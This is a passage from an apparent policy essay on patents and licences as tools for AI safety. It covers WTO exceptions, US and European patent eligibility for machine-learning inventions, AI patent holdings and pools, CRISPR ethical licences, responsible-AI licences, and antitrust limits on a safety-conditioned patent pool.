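The United States maintains that each country decides for itself whether these conditions apply, but WTO panels have disagreed. In 2020 a panel considered Saudi Arabia's treatment of a Qatari broadcaster whose programmes a pirate service was copying. The panel accepted that there was an emergency between the two countries and that it justified keeping the broadcaster from hiring Saudi lawyers, but not that security could explain the failure to prosecute the pirates.

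A bill in the US Congress would also test these limits, but by singling out owners instead of technologies. Esfandiari (2026), in *Prohibiting Adversarial Patents Act Would Limit Patent Rights of National Security-Designated Entities*, reports that House Republicans want to stop organisations on national security watchlists from receiving or enforcing US patents. Since TRIPS also limits discrimination against foreign owners, the government would probably have to rely on the security exception.

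### A patent ban for one dangerous AI capability

If a country refused patents on methods for training AI systems to break into computer networks on their own, another WTO member could complain that this discriminates against a field of technology. The country could answer that the methods are abstract ideas, but it would then have to treat similar software the same way, including software for defence.

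The public order exception fits better, because attacks on hospitals or power grids endanger lives. But the country would have to show that it needs to prevent commercial exploitation of the methods, which would be hard if it let companies sell the same tools to banks to test their own security. Its case would be strongest if it had banned the sale of such tools for reasons of public safety. Refusing the patent would then add little, as with atomic weapons, because the ban would already have removed most of the profit.

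The security exception is less certain. AI software is not fissionable material, and a panel might not count a commercial program as goods supplied to the military. A serious conflict with another state could qualify as an emergency, but a general fear of future AI misuse probably would not. Losing a case might not matter much in practice, though. Only a government can bring a WTO complaint, and few would want to do so over a patent on hacking tools. The WTO's appeals body has also had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the ruling by appealing.

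The ban would be harder to write than to defend. If it copied the wording for atomic weapons and covered only methods "useful solely" for attacks, it would cover almost nothing, because security teams use the same methods to find flaws in their own systems. A broader ban would also deny patents to those security teams.

The 1946 Act's solution for inventions with several uses would not work here either. Congress let owners of vacuum pump patents keep their rights except over atomic uses, so that the government and its suppliers could use the pumps freely. The same rule for AI would let a patent owner sue a bank's security team for using the method, but not a criminal group that used it in an attack. A government trying to discourage attacks would want the patent to remain enforceable against attackers, although the threat of a patent lawsuit would deter few criminals.

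## AI patents: who can get them and how the companies use them

Denying patents on dangerous AI methods would change little if developers couldn't get them anyway or didn't want them. In the United States in late 2026, a company has a reasonable chance of patenting a better way to train a model, but a poor chance of patenting a new use for an ordinary model. Some leading AI developers apply for very few patents.

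### Using machine learning for a new task

Recentive Analytics, a Boston company, makes software that schedules live events and television broadcasts. During the American football season, a broadcaster has to decide which game each regional station will show, and Recentive counted over a million possible arrangements a week. It patented ways of using machine learning to choose between them. In one of its methods, a computer:

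- trains a model on past events to learn how details such as venue and ticket price affect attendance or profit
- takes a user's plans and priorities for new events and produces a schedule
- updates the schedule when the plans change.

Recentive sued Fox in 2022 for infringing four patents. In April 2025 the Federal Circuit found all four ineligible under the *Alice* test. Recentive Analytics' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), the company's request for a Supreme Court hearing, reprints the ruling. Recentive had conceded that it did not invent a new kind of machine learning, and its patents allowed "any suitable machine learning technique". The judges considered repeated training and updating part of all machine learning. They also found that applying a known technique to a new field, or using it to do a human task faster, did not make it patentable.

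The court described its decision as narrow. It covers patents that apply generic machine learning to new data without improving the model, and the judges expected some improvements to machine learning to be eligible for patents.

Recentive objected that much of the progress in AI comes from adapting known techniques to new data and goals. It also warned that companies would disclose less if they could not patent this work. This worry is reasonable in general, but Recentive's own patents disclosed little about how to build a better model. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case in December 2025, according to its docket for *Recentive Analytics, Inc., Petitioner v. Fox Corp., et al* (2025).

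### Changing how a model learns

A neural network that learns one task and then trains on another often loses its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a US patent application from January 2019 for a way to prevent it. After the model has learned task A, the method estimates how important each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) is to that task. It then trains the model on task B, with a penalty for changing the parameters that matter most to task A.

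DeepMind's researchers published a version of this method in 2017. Training on task B minimises

L(θ) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

Here *L(θ)* is the model's error on task B, θᵢ is the current value of a parameter and θᵢ* is its value after task A. Fᵢ measures the parameter's importance to task A, and λ sets how strongly the parameters are protected. If λ is 1, moving a parameter 0.5 away from its task A value adds 1.25 to the total when its importance is 10, but only 0.0125 when its importance is 0.1. The model therefore learns task B mostly by changing parameters that matter little to task A.

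In March 2025 the patent office's appeal board upheld an examiner's rejection of all the claims as obvious, and added on its own initiative that they covered an abstract idea. The office's director, John Squires, led a panel that reviewed the abstract-idea finding. Squires (2025), in *Ex parte Desjardins*, agreed that the claim contained mathematics but found that it improved how the model works, by letting the model keep its earlier skills and letting users store one model instead of several. He also warned that excluding AI inventions from patents as a category would endanger American leadership in the field.

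DeepMind still did not get its patent, because Squires left the obviousness rejection in place. He thought the case showed that examiners should rely mainly on the rules on novelty, obviousness and disclosure to keep patents within proper limits.

The office made the decision precedential in November 2025, so its examiners and appeal board must follow it. In December, *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* (Kim, 2025) added it to the examiners' manual. An application must describe the invention in enough detail for a specialist to recognise the improvement, and the claim must include the steps that produce it. Asserting that a model is better is not enough. Kim said the changes were not new practice, but they gave examiners a clear example of an eligible training method.

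*Recentive* and *Desjardins* are compatible, since one concerns a new use for machine learning and the other a change to the learning itself. Together with earlier rulings that Kim lists, they suggest how US law would treat some inventions that matter for AI safety:

| Invention | Probable eligibility | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Training that preserves a model's safety behaviour when someone later retrains it | Good | *Desjardins* |
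| An ordinary classifier that searches chat logs for misuse | Poor | *Recentive* |
| A new way of analysing network traffic to detect intruders | Good | *SRI v. Cisco* (2019), on network monitoring |
| Training that makes a model better at breaking into networks | Good | *Desjardins* |

Current eligibility rules therefore favour inventions that change how a computer or model works. Many dangerous methods do that, so the rules don't favour protective inventions over dangerous ones.

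### Why an AI patent may not survive in court

The patent office's guidance does not bind the courts, so a company can obtain a patent and then lose it when suing for infringement. The Federal Circuit is still rejecting software patents as ineligible. It ruled for Google and YouTube in September 2026 (Esfandiari, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Section 101 Dismissal for Google Over Internet Advertising Patents*) and for the streaming service Hulu the following month (McDermott, 2026, *CAFC Affirms Win for Hulu*). Both cases were about advertising technology, so they are weak evidence of how the court would treat patents on training methods.

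The Supreme Court has shown no interest in revising its test. In May 2026 it declined to hear an appeal from USAA, a financial company that had won verdicts worth $222.9 million over patents on depositing cheques by phone. The Federal Circuit had invalidated the patents as abstract, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents* (2026). On 16 November the Court turned down two more petitions about computer-related inventions, as Brachmann (2026) reports in *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*.

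Congress could replace the test by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would abolish the exceptions that judges have created, including the one for abstract ideas. The act would substitute five written exclusions, including mathematical formulas on their own, purely mental processes, and processes that are "substantially economic, financial, business, social, cultural, or artistic". A scheduling method like Recentive's might still fall under the business exclusion, but DeepMind's training method probably would not.

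A&O Shearman's *The Patent Eligibility Restoration Act* (2026) summarises the bill's first hearing before the full Senate Judiciary Committee, in July 2026. Andrei Iancu, a former patent office director, testified that by 2021 all twelve Federal Circuit judges had complained publicly about the state of eligibility law. J. John Lee, who represents a technology trade association, replied that the court had upheld 85.3% of district court eligibility decisions between 2012 and 2023. They could both be right, since appeals judges may usually agree with lower courts while inventors still find it hard to predict what either will decide years after they file.

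The committee's chairman, Charles Grassley, said that members had not reached a consensus. The House version was also in committee in June, according to IPO's *119th Congress — IP Legislation Overview* (2026). If neither chamber acts, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The bill would make patents on dangerous software harder to refuse, because the government could no longer reject a hacking method as an abstract idea. Congress would have to write a specific exclusion to block such patents.

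### Europe and the need for a human inventor

European law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such" from patents, but an applicant can avoid this exclusion by claiming a computer that runs the program. The harder test is inventiveness, for which the European Patent Office counts only features that help solve a technical problem. Under its guidelines, a neural network that detects irregular heartbeats makes a technical contribution, while one that sorts documents purely by their text does not. An AI method can also make a technical contribution if its design takes account of how the computer hardware works.

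A general training method may therefore be harder to patent in Europe than in the United States. In 2022 a European appeal board refused Mitsubishi Electric a patent on a neural network with fewer connections. The network needed less memory, but the board was not convinced that it could do any particular technical task as well as a fully connected one. DeepMind's argument about saving storage might meet the same objection. Detecting intruders on a computer network, however, is a technical purpose in itself.

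Both systems require a human inventor. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied for patents in many countries on inventions he credited to DABUS, his AI system. The Federal Circuit ruled against him in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023, and the European Patent Office refused his applications. People can still patent inventions they make with AI's help. Under the US office's guidance of November 2025, AI is a tool, and the test is whether a person conceived the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete invention in their own mind.

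A researcher who asks an AI system for a safer training method and simply accepts what it produces may not meet this standard. As AI systems do more research, developers may be unable to patent a growing share of the results, including both protective and dangerous ones. Patent examiners rarely investigate who thought of an invention, so an applicant may be tempted to exaggerate the human contribution. A court can invalidate the patent if a lawsuit reveals the exaggeration.

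### Patents as protection against lawsuits

Calvin and Leung found in 2020 that large technology companies were collecting AI patents while publishing research and giving away software. They thought the companies held these patents mainly for defence, since a rival that sued would risk a countersuit. That threat works less well against a patent assertion entity, which has no products to countersue over.

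OpenAI adopted a defensive policy publicly in February 2025. In *Our approach to patents*, OpenAI (2025) promised to use its patents "only" defensively, as long as the other party does not:

- threaten or bring a claim against OpenAI
- help somebody else to do so
- "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

The last condition could cover many kinds of conduct, because OpenAI did not define harm. It might let OpenAI use a patent against a criminal group that attacks its users, but competitors could worry about how OpenAI would interpret it. The pledge therefore gives competitors less certainty than a licence would.

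OpenAI does not have many patents to use in any case. IFI CLAIMS's *Inventing AI* (2026) counted these US applications for AI inventions in 2025:

| Company | US applications |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| IBM | 460 |
| Nvidia | 401 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| xAI, DeepSeek | None found |

Patent applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so a count from July 2026 could not include everything that companies filed in 2025. But incomplete data would affect every company and can hardly explain a gap of 671 to 7. In *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (Axios, 2026), a representative of IFI CLAIMS said that some companies rely more heavily on trade secrets. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has said that "patents are for the weak".

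Patent offices worldwide granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83% in three years, although US grants were about 7% below their 2023 level, according to IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026). WIPO's *Top Generative AI Patent Trends in 2025* (2026) reports that generative AI inventions doubled in a year, from 18,862 to 37,808. The largest owners were SoftBank, Tencent and the insurer Ping An, so patent ownership is evidently a poor guide to who builds the most capable models.

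### The Shared AI License Foundation

In April 2026 a group of companies launched the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), which works much like a patent pool, an arrangement in which several owners license their patents on common terms. ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* describes who joined:

- **Founders:** Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft
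- **Other members:** Block and Figma
- **Board observers:** eBay and TD Bank Group

Members of the scheme grant non-exclusive licences to their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products build on. A consultancy led by John Amster, who co-founded the patent risk company RPX, runs the scheme. The companies involved have filed or acquired more than 33,000 patents of all kinds since 2019, but the licence covers only patents on foundation models, so it would exclude a Genentech drug patent, for example.

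SAIL's founders are particularly worried about patent assertion entities. They expect some of the many new AI patents to end up with such firms eventually. A patent's buyer generally has to respect the licences that earlier owners granted, so a firm that bought a member's patent would find it much less useful for suing other members. But the scheme does not protect members against outsiders' patents, and Google, Samsung, Nvidia and OpenAI were not members at launch.

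The licence makes all the covered methods easier for members to use, whether protective or dangerous. A pool could instead attach safety conditions to its licences, but SAIL's stated purpose is to keep legal costs from taking money away from AI development.

### How much AI investment depends on patents

At the Senate hearing, supporters of broader patent eligibility again cited Taylor's survey, in which most investors said eligibility was important to their decisions. Iancu added that investment in medical diagnostics had fallen by more than $9 billion after the Supreme Court restricted patents on them in 2012. Lee pointed out that American companies received nearly $200 billion of AI venture capital in 2025, 75% of the world total, despite the *Alice* rule.

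Neither comparison isolates the effect of patents. American AI companies attract investors for many reasons besides eligibility law, including their researchers and computing power. Diagnostic tests are also a poor guide to AI, because a rival may be able to copy a test once its inventor has published the biological discovery behind it.

The AI companies' own behaviour is better evidence that frontier AI development does not need patents to attract money. OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums while filing very few patent applications, and investors also backed xAI, which held no patents that IFI CLAIMS could find. IFI CLAIMS cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle will spend $741 billion on AI infrastructure and other investments in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. US grants of AI patents levelled off over the same few years. Withdrawing patents would therefore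 probably have little effect on frontier development.

This conclusion may not hold for smaller companies. A startup that sells one specialised tool has no huge data centre or large customer base to protect it from imitation. If its customers can see how the tool works, a patent could matter a lot to its investors. Such companies might build many AI safety tools, and a patent reward could influence them more than it influences OpenAI or Google.

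### Slow patents and short-lived models

US patent applications take more than two years on average, and some take far longer. DeepMind's application was still under rejection in September 2025, six years and eight months after its US filing date. Companies replace models much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025, so a patent application filed at launch could easily have still been pending when the model was removed.

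Suppose exclusive use of a training method would earn $100 million a year for five years, until a better method replaces it. At the 8% discount rate used earlier, those five years of exclusivity are worth $399 million. If the patent takes three years to arrive and rivals copy the method in the meantime, only the last two years of exclusivity remain, worth about $142 million. If the patent takes six years, it is worth nothing. Faster examination would help in both cases, but adding five years to the end of the term would not.

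A patent owner can sometimes claim royalties for the period between the application's publication and the patent's grant. The user must have actually known about the application, and the final claims must be substantially the same as the published ones, which they often aren't after years of argument with an examiner.

Techniques can also stay useful longer than the models that first used them. Google received a patent in 2019 on the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and the technique is still valuable seven years later. Yet rivals built their own models on it. Google's main claim covers a version with an encoder, a component that reads the input, and many later models work without a separate one. This suggests that even a patent on a fundamental technique may be fairly easy to design around.

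### Can anyone detect infringement inside a closed model?

If DeepMind eventually wins its patent and a rival uses the method on its own servers, the infringement would be hard to detect. Customers see only the finished model's answers. They may notice that the model has kept its old skills while learning new ones, but the rival could have achieved this in other ways, such as by training on a mixture of old and new data. Even publishing the model's parameters would not reveal whether the rival used the method, because the patent covers how the rival arrived at them.

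A US court can order a company to hand over training records and code, but the patent owner first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible lawsuit. That evidence might come from a research paper or a former employee, and it becomes harder to find as AI companies publish less about their methods. Patents are easier to enforce when the invention shows up in a product's visible behaviour or its connections to other software.

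A US patent also does not cover training in another country. US law does let patent owners sue over imported products made by a patented process, but the Federal Circuit decided in 2003 that this rule does not apply to information. It is unclear how a court would treat a model's parameters or the answers it sends to American users.

These difficulties make patents less useful for safety research. A company that invented a safer training method might never learn which rivals owed it royalties. An owner who refused to license a dangerous training method might also never learn who was using it, especially if a criminal group or a foreign military trained its models in secret.

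## Licences that forbid harmful uses: from gene editing to AI

AI companies mostly hold patents to protect themselves from lawsuits, but an owner can also use a patent to control how others use an invention. Some biologists have done this with gene editing, because writing conditions into a licence is much faster than waiting for a new law. Several proposals would do the same for AI, mostly through copyright licences on models and data.

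### The Broad Institute's conditions

CRISPR is a tool for cutting and changing DNA. The Broad Institute, a non-profit research centre linked to MIT and Harvard, owns some of the most important patents on it. Academics may use the Broad's CRISPR technology free of charge, but companies need a licence. Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, lists three things that agricultural companies may not do with it:

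- make a gene drive, which spreads a gene through a wild population faster than normal inheritance would and could disrupt ecosystems
- create sterile "terminator" seeds, which force farmers to buy new seed every year
- modify tobacco, except for non-commercial research or to make other products in the plants, such as medical proteins.

Monsanto accepted these terms in 2016. The Broad had licensed its patents for human medicine to Editas Medicine in 2014. Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues (2017) report in *The rise of the ethical license* that Editas agreed not to edit human embryos, eggs or sperm, or to modify animal cells to produce organs for transplant into people.

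They see several advantages in such terms. A patent owner can act without waiting for a consensus, and often understands the technology's risks before anyone else. It can sue a licensee who breaks the terms. The restrictions last only as long as the patent, which gives society some years to make its own rules. The main cost falls on the owner, because companies will pay less for a more restrictive licence.

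The farming restrictions probably cost the Broad very little. No company had ever sold terminator seeds, and gene drives are hard to make money from because the organisms spread them for free. There is no sign that any company gave up a profitable project because of the terms. The restriction on animal organs covers work with more obvious commercial value, and it may also have been less wise. In 2024 surgeons in Boston transplanted a pig kidney edited with CRISPR into a man whose own kidneys had failed.

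Whether a restriction works also depends on who else owns relevant patents. If a company needs licences from two owners, either can block a use, but if one licence is enough, the company can choose the less strict owner. The Broad avoided this problem in part of agriculture by licensing jointly with the seed company Pioneer, which controlled other CRISPR patents. The Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture* explains that the joint licence keeps all three of the Broad's restrictions.

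### Patents to force openness, and patents to block a field

The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt wanted to use patents to stop scientists from working on gene drives in secret. In 2014 he worked out, mostly on paper, how to build one with CRISPR, and filed for a patent. A few months later, a laboratory in California, which had reached the idea independently, used it to turn black fruit flies yellow, with imperfect safety controls. Esvelt feared that a single escaped fly could have spread the change across the country.

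He planned to license gene drives only to scientists who disclosed their experiments in advance and followed agreed safety procedures, according to MIT Technology Review's *Stop “Gene Spills” Before They Happen* (2016). He compared the plan to copyleft licences, which let others reuse a work only if they pass on the same conditions.

Most of the people he wanted to reach worked at universities, and American patent owners traditionally don't sue academics for basic research. They could, because US law has no general exemption for it, though EU law has one, as Calvin and Leung point out. A patent lawsuit also usually begins after somebody has used the invention, which is too late if the insects have already escaped. The plan would have worked mainly as a threat, but universities tend to take legal threats seriously.

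Stuart Newman, a biologist at New York Medical College, and the activist Jeremy Rifkin tried to block a technology altogether. In December 1997 they applied for a US patent on making chimeras by mixing human embryo cells with those of a monkey, ape or other animal. Newman had never made a chimera and did not intend to, but patent law requires only a description that would let a specialist make one. Weiss (1998) reports in *Rifkin Files Human-Chimp Chimaera Patent* that Newman wanted to stop anyone from using the method and to make the courts reconsider patents on living things.

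These two aims conflicted, because a patent would have let Newman and Rifkin sue people who made chimeras, while a refusal would leave everybody free to make them. According to BioCentury's *PTO turns down Rifkin gambit* (1999), the patent office turned them down in 1999 partly because their claims were broad enough to include a human being. They narrowed the application, and one later version, according to Patently-O's *USPTO* (2005), covered only embryos that combined human cells with cells from a non-primate animal. The office still refused. BioSpace's *U.S. Denies Patent For A Too-Human Hybrid* calls the final rejection "a victory of sorts" for Newman, since it might keep others from patenting similar creatures.

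In PBS's *Extended Interview*, Newman said he would have refused to license the patent to anyone, but probably could not have stopped some scientific research. He was pleased with the publicity, which included about 50 law review articles. A patent would have expired in December 2017, before a team of Chinese and American scientists reported in 2021 that they had grown embryos containing human and monkey cells in the lab.

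### Should governments do this instead?

In *Use the patent system to regulate gene editing*, Parthasarathy (2018) argues that governments should not leave such decisions to individual patent owners. She proposes that the US Congress set up a committee of officials, scientists, ethicists and others to sort gene-editing inventions into categories. The committee might refuse patents on editing human embryos but allow them on correcting a mutation that causes heart failure. The government would monitor the licensing of inventions that were especially important to the public, and could force owners to license them widely if the price was too high.

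Her case rests partly on gaps in other rules. For example, US law stopped the drug regulator from authorising clinical trials with edited embryos, but did not stop privately funded scientists from editing embryos in a laboratory. Patent offices also see many inventions before other regulators do. A public committee would have to explain its decisions, whereas the Broad does so voluntarily.

Feeney, Cockbain and Sterckx, in *Ethics, Patents and Genome Editing*, agree that private owners lack democratic legitimacy. They point to Myriad Genetics, which used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to keep competitors from offering cheaper tests, until the US Supreme Court invalidated key claims in 2013. Myriad relied on the same legal power that the Broad Institute uses to forbid terminator seeds. An owner with good intentions may also drop its restrictions as profits grow, and no rule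 requires its rivals to adopt them.

They doubt that Parthasarathy's committee would solve the problem. People who disagree about gene editing would also disagree about who should sit on the committee, so it could be slower than private licensing and still lack the legitimacy of ordinary legislation. They instead suggest an ethics committee at the World Trade Organization to advise all its members.

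Either approach can restrict only what a patent covers, and patents expire, stop at national borders and in many countries do not apply to research. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. He had disregarded established ethical and legal guidelines, so a patent licence was unlikely to have deterred him. Parthasarathy accepts that some people will use a technology even if it cannot be patented, and presents patents as one form of regulation among several.

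### A "troll for good"

In 2023 Cason Schmit, Megan Doerr and Jennifer Wagner proposed a scheme called Copyleft AI with Trusted Enforcement, or CAITE. It combines copyleft with the business model of patent trolls. Based on the explanation by Schmit and Wagner in Undark's *To Ingrain AI Ethics, We Should Get Creative About Copyrights*, it would work like this:

1. A developer releases a model or a training dataset free of charge. The licence contains ethical conditions, such as labelling AI-generated video or disclosing the risks of a product.
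2. The developer gives a shared "quasi-governmental" body the power to enforce the licence.
3. Anyone who builds on the model has to follow the conditions and pass them on to the next user.
4. The body looks for violations. It can issue warnings, recall a harmful model or fine the offender, and it encourages whistleblowers and companies that report themselves.
5. AI developers and people affected by AI revise the conditions as new risks appear.

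Suppose a university releases a video model under this licence, a startup adapts it, and an advertising agency uses the startup's version to make unlabelled fake videos of politicians. The university probably would not pay for a lawsuit. The shared body would hold enforcement rights from many developers and earn its income by enforcing them, as a patent troll does, so it would have the expertise and a reason to act.

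The fines are a weak point because US courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish, although a private licensor can ask for compensation. Only the owner of an exclusive right under copyright can sue for infringement, so developers might have to give the body part of their copyright as well as permission to enforce it. A legislature could solve both problems by giving the body its powers directly, but the scheme was meant to avoid waiting for slow legislation.

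Schmit and Wagner expect holdouts to find it harder to survive as more developers join, because they would lose access to the shared models and data. That might be true of small companies, but the richest AI companies train their own models on data they have collected themselves, so they could do without the shared ones. The enforcement body might end up mostly fining startups while the companies with the most capable models stayed outside the scheme.

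### Responsible AI licences

Licences with ethical conditions are already common, although no shared body enforces them. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* proposed them for AI in 2020. The best known are Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which typically let people use, adapt and share a model but forbid a list of harmful uses. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, for instance, forbids using it to harass people or to spread false information in order to harm others.

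A licence may be almost the only protection left for models that anyone can download, because users can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Researchers have also removed safeguards by deleting just 3% of such a model's parameters.

RAIL licences were the second most widely adopted type of AI licence by early 2024, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024), thanks in part to Stable Diffusion. But *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) lists several prominent model families whose open-source licences have no behavioural restrictions, including Mistral's, Alibaba's Qwen, IBM's Granite and Microsoft's Phi. Someone who wants to do what a RAIL licence forbids can often use one of these models instead. The wording also varies between RAIL licences, so a developer who combines two models may have to follow two different sets of restrictions.

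Licence restrictions tend to disappear as people build on each other's work. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 140,000 software projects on GitHub. In 35.5% of cases where a model became part of an application, the new licence replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) examined licences written for machine learning, which include those with behavioural restrictions. Applications kept these licences from the models they used in only 4.2% of cases.

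*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) similarly found that when people adapted one model to make another, licences tended to change from restrictive to permissive, even though some licences forbid this. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who shares an adapted version to include the original agreement.

These studies measure labels rather than behaviour. A programmer who puts a permissive licence on an application may mean it to cover only their own code, and most such applications are presumably harmless. But the next user sees a permissive label and has no reason to look for a ban on harassment or surveillance in an upstream licence. CAITE's third step relies on each user passing the conditions on, and evidently people often don't.

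### Does anyone own a model's parameters?

Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that the conditions in a model's copyright licence lose most of their force if nobody owns a copyright in the model. A copyright licence gives permission to do something that would otherwise infringe copyright, so if there is no copyright, people don't need permission.

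Copyright protects human expression, but a computer sets a model's parameters during training, and a court could treat them as purely functional, like the settings of a machine. The developer may own copyright in the software that runs the model, but programmers can usually write a replacement fairly easily. Henderson and Lemley think neither the parameters nor the text and images a model produces are likely to qualify for copyright.

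The developer could still rely on contract law. Suppose a person agrees to a licence, downloads a model and posts a copy on another website. A second person downloads the copy without seeing any terms and uses it to make fake nude images of a classmate. If copyright protects the model's parameters, the developer can sue the second person for copying them without permission. If it doesn't, the developer can sue only the first person, for breaking the agreement. Some courts would reject even that claim, because it would let a company use a contract to create a right that copyright law withholds.

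When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, no developer had sued for money or an injunction over licence terms that forbid harmful uses. Developers had obvious test cases, since many people were using open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued several websites for this, but under public law. Large AI companies can afford lawyers, so their failure to sue suggests that they doubted they would win or thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

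Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about this weakness. Documents that forbid harassment often also forbid customers from building a competing model, and both kinds of terms can discourage legitimate research. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and ban them directly.

A law can also make up for a weak licence. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain systems to include a hidden marker in the content those systems generate, and to make licensees keep the marker working. A developer that learns a licensee has disabled the marker must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The Act then requires the licensee to stop using the system, whether or not anyone owns a copyright in it.

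A company that keeps its model on its own servers can close the account of a customer who breaks its terms of use, without having to prove in court that it owns anything. Terms of use are therefore easier to enforce on closed models than on downloadable ones, where developers have few other ways to prevent misuse.

### Copyleft that extends to the model

*The case for contextual copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2026) proposes attaching the conditions to training data instead. Ordinary copyleft conditions on code apply to modified versions of that code. Under a contextual copyleft licence, a company that trained a generative model on the code would have to make the model open too.

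This avoids the question of who owns the parameters, because programmers clearly own copyright in code they have written. But it works only if a company needs their permission to train on the code. If a court considers the training fair use, the company can ignore the licence.

The proposal is meant to promote openness, which can conflict with safety. Outside researchers could examine an open model for flaws, but anyone could also remove its safeguards. Shanklin and colleagues accept that open AI carries a greater risk of misuse than ordinary open-source software, and they consider the licence justified only alongside regulation. A programmer mainly worried about misuse would do better with a licence that forbids training altogether, if courts would enforce it.

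### Asserting patents to slow AI down

People concerned about advanced AI have also discussed a more aggressive idea on internet forums, which is to slow development by obtaining patents on important AI techniques and suing companies that use them. Unlike a copyright licence, a patent binds people who never agreed to it, including those who developed the technique independently.

Patents on training methods would be a poor way to forbid harmful uses of AI, because developers can often design around them and the owner may never detect infringement. Patents on visible applications, such as self-driving cars, are easier to enforce, but the owner would have to file before anyone else described the application. A lawsuit can also take years, which may be too slow if AI is advancing quickly.

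Even a successful lawsuit might not stop a forbidden use. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), American courts no longer automatically order an infringer to stop. An owner with no products of its own usually gets money instead. Suppose a court lets a company keep using the invention from the earlier examples, which earns $100 million a year, in return for a royalty of $5 million a year. The royalty lowers the invention's value over 20 years from $982 million to $933 million. It would stop the project only if development cost between $933 million and $982 million.

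Campaigners could do more damage to a small company that cannot afford a long lawsuit than to a large developer. They might therefore slow startups, including those that build safety tools, and leave the largest developers with fewer competitors.

### A patent pool that requires a safety framework

Calvin and Leung suggest a more cooperative approach, in which AI developers pool their patents and license them only to companies that follow shared ethical standards. The pool could refuse licences to makers of autonomous weapons, for example. The Shared AI License Foundation sets no such conditions.

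Several large developers could pool their patents on training methods. Any company could use the patents for free if it had a safety framework, meaning a published plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities and for responding if it finds any. An independent auditor would check that the company follows its plan. The developers would refuse licences to all other companies and threaten to sue them for infringement.

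Companies that already have such a framework would find it cheap to join. The pool needs to persuade the others, and their decision depends on what the alternatives cost. Suppose that for one of them:

- a safety framework would cost $30 million a year, including delayed products
- avoiding the pool's patents by using other methods would cost $40 million a year
- infringing the patents would cost $100 million for each year of use, if the pool found out and won.

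If the pool has a 10% chance of detecting infringement and winning in court, infringement costs $10 million a year on average, and the company will probably ignore the pool. The framework becomes the cheapest option only if the chance is above 30%. Even then, the company will use another training method if one becomes available for less than $30 million a year. The pool would therefore need patents that are hard to avoid and easy to enforce, and few patents on training methods are either.

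Older patent pools had an advantage over a pool for AI because manufacturers had to use the patented technology. For example, eight companies, including Toshiba and Samsung, pooled their patents on DVD technology, and manufacturers of DVD players had to follow a common technical standard that used those patents. AI developers can train a model without following a common standard.

Some patent owners would also have reasons to stay out. Allen & Overy's *A CRISPR patent pool one step closer to reality* described plans for a gene-editing pool, but at the time the Broad and its co-owners were the only major participants known to have entered talks. OpenAI's defensive patent pledge would make it difficult to sue a company just for lacking a safety framework. Software developers can also be hostile to licence conditions. Facebook once tried to add a term to React, its popular free programming tool,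 that would have cancelled a user's licence if they sued Facebook over patents. It gave up after developers protested.

Several kinds of developers could ignore the pool:

| Developer | Why the pool has little power over it |
|---|---|
| A company with many patents of its own | It can threaten to countersue the pool's members |
| A company that trains its models abroad | The pool may have no patents there |
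| A US government agency or its authorised contractor | The owner can demand compensation but can't stop the use |
| A criminal group | The pool may never find out, and the group would probably ignore a court order |

The pool would have most influence over a medium-sized commercial developer that has few patents, depends on American customers and wants to avoid legal trouble before going public. Such a company could well adopt a framework to get the licence. Whether that made its models safer would depend on the auditor, because a company can publish a plan and then do little to carry it out.

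### What competition law would say

A single American patent owner can generally refuse a licence to anyone it likes. It is riskier for competitors to agree to refuse, and Calvin and Leung warn that a pool of this kind could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A rejected startup could argue that the largest AI companies had tried to keep it out of the market by writing a standard it could not afford to meet.

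Replying that the startup's models were dangerous might not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade engineers to compete for work on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because an agreement's legality under the Sherman Act depends on its effect on competition, and Congress had already decided that competition was desirable.

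The pool would do better to present its framework as a product standard that helps customers know which models they can trust. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court recognised that private safety standards can benefit competition if experts judge products on their merits and the procedure keeps interested companies from biasing the result. Allied Tube, which made steel pipes for electrical wiring, had instead worked with allies to pack a meeting with new members who would vote against plastic pipes. An AI pool should therefore let independent experts write the standard and apply it equally to members and outsiders. Lower requirements for small companies would also help.

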